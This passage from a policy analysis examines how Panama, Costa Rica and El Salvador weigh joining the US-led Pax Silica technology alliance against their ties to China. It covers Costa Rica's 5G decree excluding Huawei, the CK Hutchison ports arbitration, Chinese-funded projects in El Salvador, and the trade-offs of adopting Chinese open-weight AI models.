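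CK Hutchison is seeking at least $2 billion in international arbitration, equal to about 30% of the canal's revenue in its record year. Panama could lose even though its own court found the company's contract unconstitutional, because the arbitrators will judge how Panama treated an investor. If Panama loses, its action against CK Hutchison will be by far the most expensive that any of the three countries has taken against a Chinese company.

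### Costa Rica: the 5G decree

Costa Rica has the clearest written limit on Chinese suppliers. In August 2023, President Chaves's government issued a cybersecurity decree for 5G and later mobile networks. It excludes suppliers headquartered in countries that have not accepted the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. China has not accepted it, so Huawei and ZTE can't qualify, regardless of how well their equipment performs in tests.

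This is an odd way to measure security, because the convention covers how countries define computer crimes and help each other investigate them, and has no technical standards for mobile networks. South Korea had not joined either when the decree came out, so on paper the rule also affected Samsung. The government probably chose the treaty because it gave a legal reason to exclude Chinese suppliers without naming them.

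Part of the background to the decree was a 2022 attack by the Conti ransomware gang, which crippled Costa Rican government systems, including those for taxes and customs. The United States later gave $25 million for cybersecurity. But a ban on Huawei's 5G equipment would not have stopped the attack, because the gang was Russian-speaking and broke into government computers.

Huawei challenged the decree in the constitutional and administrative courts. The government nevertheless held its 5G auction in January 2025 with the restriction in force, though it is unclear whether any of the cases could still overturn the decree. When Rubio visited in February, he praised Costa Rica's position and offered help against officials who worked with foreign companies that threatened the country's cybersecurity.

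The restriction applies only to new networks, but it is still awkward for the state utility ICE, which had used Huawei equipment in its earlier mobile networks. Operators often add 5G to an existing 4G network, and the two work together most easily when the same manufacturer made both. A company with Huawei 4G equipment may have to replace some of it early or pay engineers to make it work with another manufacturer's 5G equipment.

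Suppose a national 5G network would cost Costa Rica $150 million with Huawei in the bidding and 20% more without it. The extra $30 million is about $6 for each of the country's 5 million people, spread over perhaps ten years. These figures are made up, but the real extra cost would have to be many times higher to outweigh even one large US investment.

Joining Pax Silica did not require Costa Rica to go further. The decree is already stricter than the Declaration.

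### El Salvador: a library, a stadium and a trade deal

El Salvador switched recognition from Taiwan to China in August 2018 and joined the Belt and Road Initiative that November. China promised a package of grants after President Bukele visited Beijing in 2019. The most visible result is the national library in San Salvador, which cost about $54 million and opened in November 2023. China is also building a 50,000-seat national stadium for roughly $100 million. The package also included a pier at La Libertad and a water treatment plant at Lake Ilopango.

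These projects barely conflict with Pax Silica, since none is a telecommunications network or data center. They are also gifts, so El Salvador doesn't owe China money for them. China's remaining leverage comes mostly from the unfinished stadium. A delay would embarrass Bukele but would not affect DoctorSV or his other AI programs.

El Salvador and China agreed in 2022 to negotiate a free trade agreement, but it does not appear to have taken effect. El Salvador's trade deal with the United States has moved faster, and it may limit Chinese business more than Pax Silica does. In the November 2025 framework for the deal, the two governments said they would cooperate on export controls, investment security and other countries' non-market practices. The Declaration covers similar topics, but Washington could enforce a trade agreement by raising tariffs on Salvadoran goods.

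El Salvador and Costa Rica both joined the Belt and Road Initiative in 2018, and neither has announced that it will leave. The United States still admitted both to Pax Silica. The phrase "duplicative initiatives" in the draft letter could in theory cover Belt and Road, but the US official who spoke to Reuters was talking about rival AI groups.

### Is alignment worth it?

The economic argument for siding with Washington starts with who buys the countries' exports. These are approximate shares of goods trade in the mid-2020s:

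| | Costa Rica | El Salvador |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exports to the United States | 47% | About a third |
| Exports to China | About 2% | About 1% |
| Imports from the United States | About 40% | About 30% |
| Imports from China | About 15% | About 17% |

US companies also provide roughly 70% of foreign direct investment in Costa Rica. Salvadorans abroad, nearly all of them in the United States, send home more than $8 billion a year, which is more than El Salvador earns from exporting goods. Exports are a poor measure of Panama's ties to the United States because its main business is moving other countries' cargo. About three-quarters of the cargo passing through the canal comes from or goes to the United States, compared with about a fifth for China.

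All three countries already traded with the United States before they joined Pax Silica, and cooperating with Washington has not protected that trade. Costa Rica excluded Huawei and El Salvador signed a trade agreement, but the United States still put new tariffs on most of both countries' goods. The tariffs might have been higher without good relations, but nobody can show by how much.

The security argument is stronger for networks than for most other products. A mobile network's supplier installs software updates and repairs faults for years, so its engineers need continuing access. If Beijing ordered a Chinese supplier to misuse that access, the company might find it hard to refuse. Other suppliers exist, and governments don't need proof of misuse to choose one. But replacing Huawei doesn't fix weak passwords or missing backups, which more often cause trouble for small governments.

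Supporters also argue that membership protects countries against economic coercion. China used its control of critical minerals in its 2025 tariff dispute with the United States, and small countries are easier to pressure when they are alone. However, the Declaration does not oblige members to help one another, and some of the pressure comes from the United States. Panama has faced US threats over the canal as well as Chinese anger over the ports.

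China's reaction to the January ruling is the best available evidence of how it might retaliate. Chinese officials warned Panama of severe consequences. Beijing reportedly told state companies to stop discussing new projects there, and the Chinese shipping line COSCO suspended its business at Balboa. US officials said China was detaining more Panamanian-flagged ships for inspection. This could hurt Panama's ship registry, one of the largest in the world, because owners whose ships are held for several days in Chinese ports can switch them to the Liberian flag.

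The damage to container traffic was limited, at least at first. Balboa lost traffic in the first half of 2026, partly because of the change of operators, but the five terminals' combined traffic still grew. Costa Rica and El Salvador have even less to lose directly, since they sell so little to China. Pressure through multinationals would be a bigger problem. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian exports and pressed foreign companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. China could put similar pressure on companies that manufacture in Costa Rica.

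The choice of AI models may matter more in the long run than the choice of network equipment. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expects much of the world to prefer these to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (pieces of text), a Panamanian company with five employees that processes a billion tokens a month would pay $120,000 a year. At $1 per million, it would pay $12,000. That difference could decide whether its product is worth building.

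Washington has tried to discourage the use of these models. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* describes a campaign accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, which China calls groundless. But neither the Declaration nor the published parts of the draft letter stop a Salvadoran or Costa Rican company from downloading a Chinese model. El Salvador would have trouble imposing a ban, because its AI law bars restrictions on lawful uses of open-source AI.

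Relying on China also carries risks. According to AsiaOne, Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. Companies could keep using versions they had already downloaded but might not get later ones. A government is probably safest building its services so that it can switch models, whichever country they come from.

The hardest objection to answer is that US policy may change. The Biden administration's tiered limits on chip exports lasted only four months, and the new president who takes office in January 2029 could easily ignore the Declaration if they lose interest in Pax Silica. Decisions about equipment and ports last longer. Costa Rica could repeal its decree in a day, but operators that bought European 5G equipment will probably keep it for a decade. Panama may still owe CK Hutchison compensation long after the officials who wanted the company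 out have left office.
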